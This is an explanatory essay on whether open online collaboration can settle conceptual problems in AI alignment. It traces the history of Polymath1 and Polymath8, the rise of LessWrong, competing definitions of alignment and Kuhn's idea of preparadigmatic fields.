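# Can open online collaboration solve hard conceptual problems in AI alignment?

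## The question, and what would count as an answer

In open online collaboration, people work together on a problem on the internet, where anyone can contribute and everyone can see the contributions. Volunteers have written an encyclopedia and an operating system this way, and since 2009 mathematicians have used it to work on unsolved research problems. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems reliably pursue what their designers or users intend, have used it for questions that are often much harder to state than mathematical ones.

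Three of the main venues opened within one year. On 27 January 2009 Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields medalist, announced on his blog that he would try to solve an unsolved problem with the help of anyone who cared to comment. People now call an attempt made this way, through many short public comments, a polymath project. Open Access News' *More on the Polymath project* (2009) reprints part of the account of the experiment that he and the writer Michael Nielsen later published in *Nature*. Also on 27 January, Overcoming Bias, a group blog on human rationality, posted an update on a planned new site, LessWrong. A test version went live on 26 February and ordinary users could publish posts from 5 March, according to Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community*. MathOverflow, where research mathematicians put questions to one another, followed on 28 September.

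LessWrong was connected to alignment from the start. According to the site's *History of Less Wrong*, its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had made less progress on AI safety than he wanted, so he turned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought the work required, hoping to find and train other researchers. To publish a post, users needed only 20 upvotes on their comments, according to *Posting now enabled on Less Wrong*, and did not need a degree or university position.

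Polymath groups have since proved new theorems. It is much less clear whether the same approach can settle alignment questions, because for many of them there is no agreement on how to state the question or test an answer.

### AI alignment in outline

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. They adjust a very large set of internal numbers until the system's outputs score well on some measure. A high score does not guarantee that the system pursues what the developers intended, especially in situations that training did not cover. Much of the daily work on this problem is engineering. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) lists reinforcement learning from human feedback (people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer), along with methods for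 making models robust, inspecting their internal workings and evaluating them after release.

Some of that work produces measurable results. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), an informal overview, reports that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, including how closely they follow their developer's written specification, but that this improvement has not kept pace with the rising stakes. So alignment is only partly a philosophical problem. But researchers disagree about what these measures are supposed to measure.

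*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three meanings of "alignment". Some researchers call a system aligned if it reliably does the task its developers or users set. Others call a system misaligned if its use creates or worsens undesirable social trends, even when it works as its maker intended. An example is a recommender system that maximises clicks and polarises its users. A third group, who brought the phrase "AI alignment" into use around 2016, worry that a future system might optimise for something its makers never wanted and escape their control.

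These aims can conflict. If alignment means doing the task well, training a model to make fewer factual errors is progress. Someone worried about loss of control may not welcome the same change unless it comes with other precautions, because it makes the system more competent without making its goals any safer. Two people can therefore read the same result in a forum thread and disagree about whether it is progress or a setback, without either being mistaken.

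Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, goes further and denies that there is a single problem to solve. He argues that alignment presumes a stable and identifiable set of human intentions or values, and that the goal is unattainable where someone does specify it concretely. He adds that attaining it where it looks attainable would not necessarily prevent the harm, because much of the harm will come from interactions among many people and machines. His charge of vagueness seems stronger against definitions that appeal to the values of humanity at large than against a narrow aim, such as getting a model to carry out one person's plain instruction. Even if his conclusion is wrong, a public project still faces a practical difficulty, because its members need some way to know when they have finished.

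### Exact problems and conceptual problems

One exactly stated problem is to show that for any two positive numbers *a* and *b*, the average (*a* + *b*)/2 is at least √(*ab*). The square of √*a* − √*b* cannot be negative, so *a* − 2√(*ab*) + *b* ≥ 0. Adding 2√(*ab*) to both sides and halving gives the result. Anyone who knows school algebra can check this proof and has to accept it, whatever they think of its author. Research problems in mathematics are much harder to solve, but for many of them, too, everyone knows beforehand what a solution would look like.

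A conceptual problem is one whose main difficulty lies in finding the right definition or question. One example is the problem of defining what it means for an AI system to know something it does not say. This matters for alignment because people who rely on the system would want to hear about anything it has detected but left out. One possible definition is that a system knows a fact if someone could compute that fact from the system's internal state. But by that definition, a photograph of a chessboard would know the best move, since a chess program could work it out from the picture. The definition could be limited to simple computations, but it would then have to specify how simple, and justify that limit. Each revision invites a new counterexample, and participants have no accepted test for when to stop.

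Conceptual problems can sometimes be solved. In 1936 Alan Turing gave an exact definition of what a person can calculate by following rules, and mathematicians came to accept it partly because it covered the same functions as definitions others had reached in quite different ways. Such agreement is a check on a definition, though a slower and less decisive one than a proof. Researchers in agent foundations, the part of alignment research that seeks mathematical definitions of agency, goals, reasoning and decision, hope for something similar. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a page explaining the research group Dovetail's work, describes many of the group's problems as "deconfusion or finding definitions".

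The title of that page comes from Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher who published *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* in 1962. Kuhn had spent a year among behavioural and social scientists and noticed that they could not agree on the fundamental problems and practices of their own disciplines, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn (1922—1996)* recounts. On his account, every science begins this way. Rival schools start from different theories and methods, all facts seem equally relevant, and researchers spend much of their energy arguing with other schools over fundamentals. This period ends when one school solves problems that its rivals share, so impressively that most of them join it. Kuhn called such a solution a paradigm, in the narrower of his two senses of the word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, it suggests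 new puzzles and ways to approach them, and is the standard by which researchers judge the answers.

Alignment researchers often call their field preparadigmatic, meaning that it has no such shared model yet. Some object to the label on the grounds that Kuhn's evidence consists of selected case histories, or that people who want to build a safe machine agree about ends far more than early physicists did. Those who accept the label disagree about how a first paradigm would arise. Only a fairly modest part of Kuhn is useful for judging public collaboration. Without an accepted solution to serve as a standard, a newcomer cannot tell which comments in a discussion are progress, and the veterans may not agree either. Nora Ammann, in a series of LessWrong posts that began in 2023, asked what counts as evidence in alignment research and how anyone should measure progress. *Epistemic Norms for AI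 Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes to turn ideas from her posts into binding rules, including preregistration, which means announcing a study's design before its results are in. That such a proposal was still worth making three years later suggests that the field is far from settled standards.

### Three ways of working in the open

People use "open collaboration" for at least three different activities, and success in one is weak evidence about the others.

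In a broadcast search, an organiser announces a problem to many people, hoping that one of them has the answer. The solvers work separately and don't need to talk to each other. Companies do this when they post a laboratory problem on a website and offer a prize. *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* studies such postings. The organiser needs a problem statement that a stranger can understand and a way to recognise a good answer.

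Divided work suits decomposable problems, which split into parts that different people can handle without understanding the whole. Thousands of home computers can search for a new largest prime number because each tests its own candidates, and birdwatchers can each report on their own district. In such projects the hard thinking goes into dividing the problem, and somebody usually does that before most contributors join.

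Gowers instead wanted a shared discussion in which people build on each other's unfinished thoughts. He asked about a problem that "does not naturally split up into a vast number of subtasks" (Scientific American, *Problem Solved, LOL*). Nielsen's *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?* (2009) reproduces most of the proposal with a commentary. Gowers gave two reasons to expect that having more people would help. First, solving a problem sometimes takes luck, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who gets lucky. Second, people know different things, so one person may see at once that a conjecture another would spend weeks on is already known to be false.

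The argument from luck can be put in figures. If each person independently has a 1 percent chance of hitting on the key idea, the chance that at least one of *n* people does is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 33 percent for forty people. For the argument to hold, the forty have to think independently, which they may stop doing once they read each other's comments. They also have to recognise the key idea when it appears, which is easy if the idea leads to a proof but much harder if it is a proposed definition of knowledge.

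Neither of Gowers's reasons depends much on discussion. Both would support a broadcast search nearly as well, and Nielsen remarked that even "just broadcast search" would be enormously useful if it found the right person for a small conjecture. Gowers also hoped that every big idea breaks down into a sequence of small ones, so that the group can reach it with no individual "having to think all that hard". This hope is specific to shared discussion, but it rests on a contestable empirical claim.

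The three activities mix in practice. Nielsen compared the proposal with open-source software, where programmers divide the labour as they discover what the problem needs. Gowers wanted technical results written as modules, short statements that others could use without understanding the proofs. A discussion that goes well may in this way let people divide up a problem that nobody could split at first.

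Franzoni and Sauermann (2014), in *Crowd science*, use two features, open participation and open sharing of intermediate inputs, to separate what they call crowd science from innovation contests and traditional science. These features are also a useful test of how open a project is. A prize contest usually has only open participation, because entrants have good reason to keep half-finished work to themselves. Polymath projects and arguments in the comments on LessWrong have both features.

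### Four questions and four outcomes

We can only meaningfully compare projects as different as a number theory seminar on a blog and a debate about rational choice if we ask the same questions about each. Four questions cover most of what we need to know.

1. Was the problem exactly stated at the start?
2. Did it decompose into parts that people could work on separately?
3. What was the check, that is, the accepted way to tell whether a contribution was correct or was progress?
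4. Who supplied the decisive idea?

A problem that is stated exactly often comes with a way to check the work, but not always. A group may know precisely what it wants to prove and still be unable to tell whether this week's approach is bringing it closer. A vague project can have a firm check if the organisers appoint a judge, although others will accept the verdict only as far as they trust the judge. Some checks also take more work than others. Every participant can see at a glance whether a number has gone down, and a computer can verify a suitably written proof without anyone having to trust its author, but an expert may need days to check a long informal argument.

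The public record makes the decisive idea much easier to trace, since anyone can look up who wrote what and when. Gowers expected people to argue over which ideas had mattered most, but thought they would at least have the evidence. Counting comments will not settle such arguments. Nielsen cites a study of open-source projects in which the number of contributions that changed *l* lines of code fell off roughly as *l*<sup>−1.13</sup>. If that rule held from one line up to ten thousand, about two thirds of contributions would be under a hundred lines, and together they would contain less than 2 percent of the code. Nielsen suspected that these small contributions still mattered for momentum and morale, which may well be right. But a project's result can come from very few of its many participants, and the project has then worked more like a broadcast search than like the distributed mind that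 Gowers hoped for.

A project counts as solved if its participants reached the stated goal and the result passed the check. It counts as partly solved if they proved a special case or a weaker version, or produced a piece that someone else later needed. It counts as stalled if the discussion died out before anyone reached the goal. Stalls are sometimes temporary, and a stalled project can leave useful work behind, as with the polymath project whose problem one mathematician finished years later. Each verdict should therefore include its date.

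The remaining outcome, in which a group turns its problem into a better question, matters most for alignment. It is also the easiest to claim without justification, because almost any failed discussion leaves its members feeling that they understand the difficulty better. Under a stricter standard, the new question should be more exact than the old one, so that people can say what would answer it, and researchers who took no part in the discussion should have found it worth working on. A clever reformulation that only its inventors use would still count as a stall.

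Even a clear success does not show how much openness contributed. Nobody gives the same problem separately to a small, closed group of specialists for comparison. If a crowd solves a problem in weeks, a good specialist may have been about to solve it anyway.

The record also overrepresents successes. A project that ends in a theorem leaves a paper, press coverage and participants who are glad to explain how they did it, and two of the earliest academic studies of online mathematics studied Polymath1, which succeeded. When a thread peters out, few people write up why they stopped, and no one keeps a full list of the problems that people have posted on blogs hoping others would join in. The success rate among known projects is therefore likely to overstate a new project's chances, by an amount that nobody can calculate, and a prospective organiser can learn more from a well-documented failure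 than from another success.

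## Polymath1: a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, 2009

Gowers took his first problem from combinatorics, the mathematics of finite arrangements of objects. Popular accounts describe the problem as noughts and crosses on a board with many dimensions. Anyone can work out the smallest cases by hand, but the general theorem is hard to prove.

### The theorem

Let [*k*]ⁿ be the set of all strings of *n* whole numbers from 1 to *k*. When *k* = 3 and *n* = 2, there are nine strings, from 11 to 33. They fill a three-by-three board if the first number gives the row and the second gives the column.

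A combinatorial line comes from a template, which is a string with the letter x in at least one position. Replacing every x with 1, then every x with 2, and so on up to *k*, produces the *k* strings of the line. The template 2x gives 21, 22 and 23, the middle row of the board, and xx gives the diagonal 11, 22, 33. The other diagonal, 13, 22, 31, is not a combinatorial line, because its first number rises while its second falls, and every x in a template must take the same value. The board therefore has seven lines: three rows, three columns and one diagonal.

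At most six cells can be filled without completing a line, because each row needs a gap. Leaving 11, 23 and 32 empty achieves six, since every row, every column and the one diagonal then has a gap.

The participants published their proof under the joint pseudonym D. H. J. Polymath. *A new proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem* (Polymath, 2009) gives the size of the largest line-free set for *k* = 3 and *n* from 1 to 6 as 2, 6, 18, 52, 150 and 450. The share of the whole board in these sets falls from two thirds to about 62 percent, and the theorem implies that it eventually falls below any positive level. The theorem states that for every whole number *k* and every density δ > 0, there is a number *n*₀ such that for all *n* ≥ *n*₀, every subset *A* of [*k*]ⁿ with at least δ*k*ⁿ members contains a combinatorial line.

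The case *k* = 2 has a short proof. Each string corresponds to the set of positions where it has a 2, and two strings form a line exactly when one set contains the other. Starting with the empty set and adding the *n* positions one at a time in random order gives a chain of *n* + 1 sets, each containing the one before. A line-free collection can include at most one set from this chain, so a set picked at random from a random chain belongs to the collection with probability at most 1/(*n* + 1). Any particular set of size *m* is picked with probability 1/(*n* + 1) divided by the number of sets of that size. The collection therefore cannot have more members than there are sets of the most common size, which is half of *n* (rounded down if *n* is odd). For *n* = 10 the limit is 252 sets out of 1,024, or about 25 percent, and for *n* = 100 it is about 8 percent.

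Nobody had an argument of this kind for *k* = 3. Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson had proved the theorem for every *k* in 1991, but they used ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behaviour of systems under a repeated transformation. Their proof relied on the axiom of choice and could not, even in principle, show how large *n* has to be. Gowers wanted an elementary proof, meaning one that reasons directly about finite sets, though such a proof can still be very difficult.

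Another reason to want a new proof was that the theorem implies Endre Szemerédi's famous 1975 theorem, and new proofs of Szemerédi's theorem had repeatedly given mathematicians new methods. Szemerédi proved that any set containing a fixed share of the numbers from 1 to *N* contains evenly spaced runs of any chosen length, once *N* is large enough. The density Hales–Jewett theorem implies this because every combinatorial line becomes a run of evenly spaced numbers when the digits run from 0 to *k* − 1 and each string is read as a number in base *k*. In base 3, for example, the template x0x gives 000, 101 and 202, which are 0, 10 and 20.

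So the participants knew from the start that the theorem was true, but not whether they could find an elementary proof. Gowers limited the risk by setting the modest goal of making one particular approach work for *k* = 3, or explaining why it could not. Even so, he put the chance of success at "substantially less than 100%", as Nielsen (2009) recalls in *The Polymath project*.

### The proposal and its rules

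On 26 January 2009, Nielsen posted the text of a talk arguing that online tools would let scientists collaborate on a much larger scale. Gowers proposed his experiment the next day. He expected a large group to benefit from luck, varied knowledge and varied temperaments, since some mathematicians like to throw out ideas and others prefer to criticise them or work out the details.

His rules were meant to make written mathematics more like conversation. He asked for short comments, each containing roughly one thought, and he welcomed ideas that were half-formed or might turn out to be silly. Participants were to be polite, and any paper would appear under a collective name. The most unusual rule was that nobody should write anything that required them "to go away and do some calculations on a piece of paper", because the others would then see only the finished results and couldn't build on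 the thinking that led to them.

Barany (2010), in *But this is blog maths and we're free to make up conventions*, studied the project as a sociologist some months afterwards, using the blog threads and the wiki. He found that Gowers began with twelve rules and expanded them to fifteen before the launch, and that participants treated the ban on private calculation as a guiding principle rather than a strict rule. Many comments were longer and more worked out than Gowers had wanted. Barany described the resulting discussion as something between a conversation and an exchange of papers.

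### From the first comment to "probably" solved

The mathematical discussion opened on 1 February. The Mathematical Association of America (2009) reports that the first replies came from Jozsef Solymosi, a mathematician at the University of British Columbia; Jason Dyer, a high school teacher in Arizona; and Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, another Fields medalist. By Nielsen's count, participants posted nearly 300 substantive mathematical comments within a week.

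Gowers's original approach turned strings into a network. The network has three groups of points, each with one point for every possible set of positions. Two sets from different groups determine a string if they do not overlap, and their points are linked if that string belongs to *A*. For *U* from the first group and *V* from the second, the string has 1s on *U*, 2s on *V* and 3s elsewhere. For *V* and a set *W* from the third group, it has 2s on *V*, 3s on *W* and 1s elsewhere, and for *U* and *W* it has 1s on *U*, 3s on *W* and 2s elsewhere. Three points with links between every pair form a triangle. The three strings that correspond to those links agree on *U*, *V* and *W*, and on the remaining positions one string has all 1s, another all 2s and the third all 3s. They form a combinatorial line, unless no positions remain and all three strings are the same.

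Each string in *A* produces one of these useless triangles, and no two of them share a link, so destroying them all means deleting many links. The triangle removal lemma is a standard result that if a network has relatively few triangles, deleting relatively few links is enough to destroy them. So there ought to be many more triangles than the useless ones, and some of them would give genuine lines. But the lemma needs a network in which a fair share of the possible links exist. Only 3ⁿ of the 4ⁿ pairs of sets from two groups do not overlap, which is about 6 percent when *n* = 10 and almost none when *n* = 100. The participants had to find a version of the lemma that works for such a sparse network, or a different approach.

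A single column of comments soon became hard to follow. Dyer and others began to identify separate lines of discussion, and after some debate and a poll, Gowers divided the work between threads on his own blog and Tao's. Each thread had its own block of comment numbers so people could cite any remark exactly. The Polymath wiki lists the blocks: 300–399 for triangle removal, 400–499 for a related question about what makes a set behave randomly, and 500–599 for possible proof strategies. Tao hosted work on upper and lower limits for small cases, and a reading seminar in the 600s where participants tried to understand the difficult existing proofs. Nielsen set up the wiki about two weeks into the project to hold background material and longer arguments.

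WordPress, the blog software, caused some trouble. Participants could not edit their own comments, so a mistyped formula stayed on the page unless Gowers or Tao corrected it, and the software turned a bracketed 48 in one comment into a smiley. Barany argues convincingly that dealing with such problems took up a large part of the group's effort. They matter less for explaining how the group found the proof, since people could have had much the same discussion on other software.

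As the threads multiplied, the aim widened from testing Gowers's approach to finding any combinatorial proof. The successful strategy was a density increment, which Klaus Roth had pioneered in the 1950s for the first case of Szemerédi's theorem. Suppose *A* has density δ and contains no line. The strategy is to find a smaller grid inside the original one where *A* has density at least δ + *c*, for some positive *c* that depends only on δ. Since *A* still contains no line there, the same step applies again. If *A* starts at density 0.2 and gains at least 0.01 each time, its density would exceed 1 within 81 steps, which is impossible. So *A* must contain a line, provided the original grid is large enough to allow that many steps.

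The hard part is finding the smaller grid. Mathematicians usually first find a set with a simple structure in which *A* is unusually dense, then show that they can cut this set into smaller grids. In at least one of these grids, *A* must be at least as dense as it is in the whole set. The wiki has two outlines of such an argument for *k* = 3. One is marked "ultimately didn't work", and the other "seems to be OK but more checking needed".

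*Polymath's combinatorial proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem* (2012), an exposition by an outside mathematician, describes the successful proof as modelled on an earlier density-increment argument. The wiki's working notes include a modified version of a density-increment argument that Miklós Ajtai and Szemerédi had used for a related theorem. Polymath also says that ergodic methods partly inspired the discovery of one step. Much of the decisive idea therefore seems to have come from the literature, and the group's achievement was to work out which old arguments would carry over and how to repair them. This fits Gowers's argument from varied knowledge better than his argument from luck.

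Ideas could also develop quickly. On 24 February Gowers wrote "Got it!", promised details in an hour, after a lecture, and predicted that they would appear as comment 812. On 10 March, 37 days after the launch, he announced that the problem was "probably" solved.

The group had by then gone beyond its original goal. In earlier work on Szemerédi's theorem, mathematicians had found it much harder to extend the result to longer runs than to prove it for runs of three numbers. Here, once the participants had proved the case *k* = 3, extending the proof to every larger *k* was straightforward. The group admitted that it did not fully understand why.

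### Writing the proof down

The paper appeared in October 2009, seven months after the announcement. Scientific American's *Project Polymath* (2010) attributes the delay to the argument being scattered across hundreds of comments. Someone had to put the pieces in order before an outsider could check the proof, and that work was much closer to ordinary mathematical writing than to the experiment Gowers had proposed.

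The proof also gave the first limits on how large *n* must be. For *k* = 3, it is enough for *n* to be a tower of 2s (2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on) whose height is at most a constant times 1/δ². A tower of four 2s equals 65,536, and a tower of five has almost 20,000 digits. For larger *k*, the limits grow even faster. Other mathematicians have since reworked the argument. *A simple proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem* (2012) keeps its general plan but simplifies it considerably. *HJ numbers revisited* (2026) obtains much smaller limits for general *k*, though they are still enormous. This later work is good evidence that the proof is correct and useful to people who took no part in finding it.

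Tim Austin, a mathematician, drew on some of the blog comments to find a new ergodic proof of the theorem, which he made public before the participants had written up their own. He could do so because the unfinished work was open to everyone. *Density Hales-Jewett and Moser numbers* (Polymath, 2010) is a separate paper on small cases, which were easier to divide among participants than the main proof. Participants searched for large line-free sets partly by computer and kept the best known bounds in a shared spreadsheet, so anyone could see whether a number had improved.

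Polymath1's problem counts as solved in 2009 by the standard set out earlier. The problem was stated exactly, the accepted way to check a solution was for experts to read its proof, and the result was more general than the original goal.

### How many people did the work

Published figures for the size of the project differ because people counted different things. After the first week, Nielsen counted about 14 people who had made substantive mathematical contributions. At seven weeks, he counted 23 people with notable contributions in the wiki's timeline of progress. Gowers and Nielsen, in their *Nature* article, report 27 people and about 800 mathematical comments for the 37 days up to the announcement. Gargiulo, Castaldo and colleagues (2021), in *A collaborative path to scientific discovery*, collected all posts from 1 February to 4 July 2009 on the blogs that the wiki links to, and found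 1,867 by 118 users.

Gargiulo and colleagues found that the most active tenth of those users wrote about 80 percent of the posts. That is roughly 12 people with some 125 posts each, while the other 106 averaged three or four. At the time, the mathematician Edmund Harriss put the number of active people at about ten in *Polymath* (2009), and Scientific American reported that six professional mathematicians did most of the work. Gowers had expected dozens of contributors, but wrote that the number "settled down to a handful, all of whom I knew personally".

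Justin Cranshaw and Aniket Kittur, researchers in human–computer interaction, examined the same record in *The Polymath Project* (2011), focusing on leadership and how established members dealt with newcomers. *Toward a Comparative Cognitive History* (2012) summarises their findings. A small fraction of contributors, notably Gowers and Tao, created most of the content, but almost everyone who took part contributed something influential. This is the best evidence that the less active participants mattered. It does not show that they were necessary for the proof, because a comment can influence a discussion without supplying anything that the core group would have missed.

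Both studies give the two leaders a large role. Barany argues that their frequent assessments showed participants which ideas deserved attention, and that without them the group would have had to rely more on other tools, such as the wiki. One participant complained cheerfully that it was tough to keep up with "a certain pair of powerhouses". A project with less prominent leaders would have to find another way to sort good ideas from bad. In Inverse's *Dream Teams*, Kittur later called Polymath1 "a bit of a perfect storm" because it began when people happened to be experimenting with new ways of working together online.

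Gowers might not have got the same theorem by emailing a few friends, because he did not know beforehand which of his acquaintances would have the time and the right knowledge. An open invitation let them select themselves. A few days into the project, he compared it to driving a car and normal research to pushing one. Tao and the mathematician Gil Kalai suggested that the project differed little in its broad principles from ordinary mathematical research. Both views are compatible with the record, since the participants may have worked in a familiar way, but faster and with more people.

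Gowers decided that the project "could not really be described as massive". He had hoped that many people could each make a small contribution, and had not fully realised that "even to make a small contribution one must understand the big picture". He left open whether this is true of all mathematical research or only of the way he had organised the project.

Nielsen thought organisation was at least part of the answer. As a discussion grows, people spend more time following it and less working on the problem, and he guessed that Polymath1 was already near the limit. Programmers can join an open-source project by reading the current code, without studying the discussions behind it, and can start with a small item from a list of known bugs. Players can also join a collective chess game late, because only the current position matters. Polymath1 had no up-to-date statement of where the proof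 stood. The wiki might have provided one, but Barany found that participants used it mainly for background.

The wiki listed jobs for casual visitors, such as adding to the bibliography or finding a way to speed up the search program. These jobs required little understanding of the whole project, but they were not part of the main proof. Polymath1 therefore gives some support to Nielsen's view that better organisation can bring in more people, but it does not show that a larger group would have found the central argument sooner.

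## Polymath8: narrowing the gaps between primes, 2013–2014

The members of Polymath1 had no running measure of how close they were to a proof. Polymath8, which began four years later, had one that anybody could follow: an upper limit on a certain gap between prime numbers, which the group tried to push down. Polymath (2014), in *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project*, collected first-hand accounts from ten people who took part or followed along. (The collection dates Gowers's original proposal to 2007, two years too early.)

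Primes become rarer as numbers grow. The average gap between consecutive primes is about 14 near a million and about 28 near a trillion. Yet pairs that differ by only 2, such as 17 and 19, still occur among large primes, and the twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many of them. Mathematicians write H₁ for the smallest gap that occurs between consecutive primes infinitely often, so the conjecture is that H₁ = 2. Nobody had proved that H₁ was finite until May 2013, when Yitang Zhang, who had published little in the area for over a decade, proved that it is at most 70,000,000.

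### From tuples to gaps

Zhang's argument uses admissible tuples. A list of *k* whole numbers is an admissible *k*-tuple if, for every prime *p*, the numbers leave fewer than *p* different remainders on division by *p*. The triple (0, 2, 4) is not admissible, because its remainders on division by 3 are 0, 2 and 1. One of *n*, *n* + 2 and *n* + 4 is therefore always a multiple of 3, so all three are prime only once, as 3, 5 and 7. The triple (0, 2, 6) is admissible, because its remainders are all 0 on division by 2 and only 0 and 2 on division by 3, and three numbers cannot leave all five or more remainders of a larger prime. Nothing obvious prevents *n*, *n* + 2 and *n* + 6 from all being prime again and again, as in 5, 7, 11 and 11, 13, 17.

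G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood conjectured that for every admissible *k*-tuple there are infinitely many *n* for which all the shifted numbers are prime. Zhang proved the much weaker result that, if *k* is at least 3,500,000, at least two of them are prime for infinitely many *n*. Those two primes are no further apart than the first and last entries of the tuple, so one can lower the bound by finding a smaller *k* that still works or a narrower tuple with the same *k*. The best tuples are roughly *k* log *k* wide, according to Polymath8's wiki, *Bounded gaps between primes*.

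To show that a given *k* works, mathematicians use a sieve, which here gives each *n* a non-negative weight *w*(*n*) that is large when the shifted numbers look likely to be prime. They add up *w*(*n*) × (*P*(*n*) − 1) over a long range of *n*, where *P*(*n*) is how many of the shifted numbers are prime. If the total is positive, at least one term must be positive, so for some *n* at least two of the shifted numbers are prime.

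Calculating the total requires knowing how evenly the primes are spread among the remainders they leave when divided by a given number. Primes above 5 end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 about equally often, and the sieve needs the same kind of evenness for divisors much larger than 10. The classical Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem guarantees this on average for divisors up to about the square root of the numbers in question. With only that range of divisors, the sieve that Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım devised "barely fails", as *The work of James Maynard* (2022) puts it. Zhang got slightly past the square root by restricting himself to divisors with no large prime factors, which was enough for the sieve to work.

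### From 70,000,000 to 4,680

Zhang had not tried to find the best bound, and wrote that finding it was an open problem he would not discuss. Others began lowering his bound at once. Mark Lewko remarked on MathOverflow that replacing one crude estimate gave 63,374,611, Timothy Trudgian posted a short paper with 59,874,594, and on 30 May Scott Morrison announced 59,470,640 on a blog, where commenters began to improve on his figure. Tao meant to spend a few minutes on the problem but kept coming back, because ten minutes of work could briefly give him the world record.

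On 4 June, Tao (2013) proposed in *Polymath proposal* that the activity become a polymath project with two goals, to lower the bound further and to understand and clarify Zhang's argument. The lowest bound that day was 4,802,222. Some objected that such a prominent project might discourage others from working on the subject, but most reactions were favourable. Morrison's post became, in retrospect, the project's first thread.

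| Date | Bound on H₁ | *k* | Main source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | 70,000,000 | 3,500,000 | Zhang's theorem |
| 30 May | 59,470,640 | 3,500,000 | Morrison's narrower tuple |
| Early June | about 390,000 | 34,429 | The best weights of the existing kind |
| June | about 280,000 | 26,024 | A paper by Pintz, which the group corrected |
| End of June | below 7,000 | below 1,000 | Gains in every part of the argument |
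| 27 July | 4,680 | 632 | Better estimates of how evenly primes are spread |
| November | 600 | 105 | Maynard's new sieve |
| Spring 2014 | 246 | 50 | Larger computations and the epsilon trick |

By the second week of June, a few participants had read all of Zhang's paper together online, and the project soon settled into five groups, which Tao compared to a factory production line. Zhang had divided his estimates of the spread of the primes into three types. One group worked on Types I and II, which needed long but fairly standard arguments. Another worked on Type III, which drew on deep results from algebraic geometry. A third group combined these estimates into a single statement about the primes, a fourth used that statement in the sieve to obtain a value of *k*, and a fifth looked for the narrowest admissible tuple with *k* entries.

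If someone improved a Type I estimate, the third group could use it to strengthen the combined statement without redoing the Type III work. The sieve group then found that a smaller *k* was enough, and the tuple group looked up or searched for a narrower tuple and posted the new bound. Participants later automated much of this. A few lines of code turned a better estimate into a new *k*, and a public database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) recorded the narrowest known tuple for every *k* up to 5,000. Tao recalled in *Closing Prime Gap*, a magazine article from that November, that at times the bound was falling "every thirty minutes".

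People outside the project supplied several of the largest gains. When *k* fell to about 6,000, an error term that the sieve group had been able to ignore became too large. Pintz, who had been following the project, sent a better way to truncate the sieve, and *k* dropped to about 5,000 almost immediately. Étienne Fouvry, Emmanuel Kowalski, Philippe Michel and Paul Nelson gave the project a simpler and stronger treatment of Type III, which came from their earlier work on a related question, and joined the discussion. Michel thought that without an open project they would never have dared to publish such a technical improvement and would probably have forgotten it. His testimony is better evidence for the value of openness than how quickly *k* fell, because it concerns a particular idea that, by his account, would otherwise have gone unpublished.

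### Why participants thought it worked

Andrew Sutherland, an MIT researcher who did not specialize in this part of number theory, joined because the search for narrow tuples was almost self-contained. He named four advantages of the project: the problem was famous enough to attract people, the bound measured even small steps, Tao was a capable leader who could see the whole, and the work split into nearly independent parts, so one might speed up when another slowed down. Sutherland claimed only that these advantages were enough in this case, not that a project needs all four.

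James Maynard, who joined for the second phase, said the work could be done in short bursts, which helped because he was travelling. He also valued the mix of people with theoretical and computational skills, and feeling free to post half-finished ideas. Tao also mentioned the appeal of getting a quick reward from short periods of thought.

The accounts agree well, though people who had found the project tedious were unlikely to volunteer one. They also suggest that Polymath8 differed from Polymath1, where Gowers had concluded that even a small contribution required understanding the big picture. Wouter Castryck, for example, joined Polymath8 for the programming challenge of finding narrow tuples and learned the rest of Zhang's proof gradually. Even so, Tao estimated that only "a dozen or two" people were active participants, much like Polymath1. Dividing the work let people with different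 skills contribute but did not make the group much larger, while many more mathematicians and students watched.

The public number may also have had a disadvantage. In early June the sieve group found the best possible weights of the kind that Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım had used. A participant soon pointed out that others had already solved the same optimisation problem. After that, the obvious way to lower the bound was to improve the estimates later in Zhang's paper, and participants spent much of the summer doing so. But the next large advance came from changing the kind of weights.

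### Maynard's sieve

Maynard was a graduate student working on closely related problems when Zhang announced his theorem. He read several of the project's posts while studying Zhang's paper, but he took no part in the first phase and intended to avoid anything too close to it, so as not to compete. One day he returned to some ideas about the sieve from several months earlier and saw how to get past the obstacle that had stopped him.

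The older weights depended on the divisors of the product of all the shifted numbers. In *Small gaps between primes*, Maynard (2013) let the weights depend on the divisors of each shifted number separately. Atle Selberg had once suggested similar weights, and Goldston and Yıldırım had tried a restricted version, but nobody had seen how much such weights could achieve. Maynard's weights gave H₁ ≤ 600 using only the classical theorem, with none of Zhang's new estimates. Maynard also proved that clusters of three, four or any larger number of primes recur within a bounded distance, which Zhang's method could not do.

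Choosing the weights reduces to choosing a function *F* of *k* non-negative variables whose sum is at most 1. Suppose that swapping any two variables leaves *F* unchanged. Let *I* be the integral of *F*², and let *J* be the result of integrating *F* over one variable, squaring, and then integrating over the remaining variables. If some *F* makes *kJ*/*I* larger than 4, then *k* works. The constant function *F* = 1 gives 2*k*/(*k* + 1), which is less than 2 for every *k*, so a different *F* is needed. Maynard found a suitable one for *k* = 105, and the narrowest known tuple of that size has width 600.

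Maynard's result arrived in the autumn, while the group was proofreading its long paper proving the bound of 4,680. The best bound on H₁ no longer depended on Zhang's new estimates or on the group's improvements to them, which had taken most of the summer.

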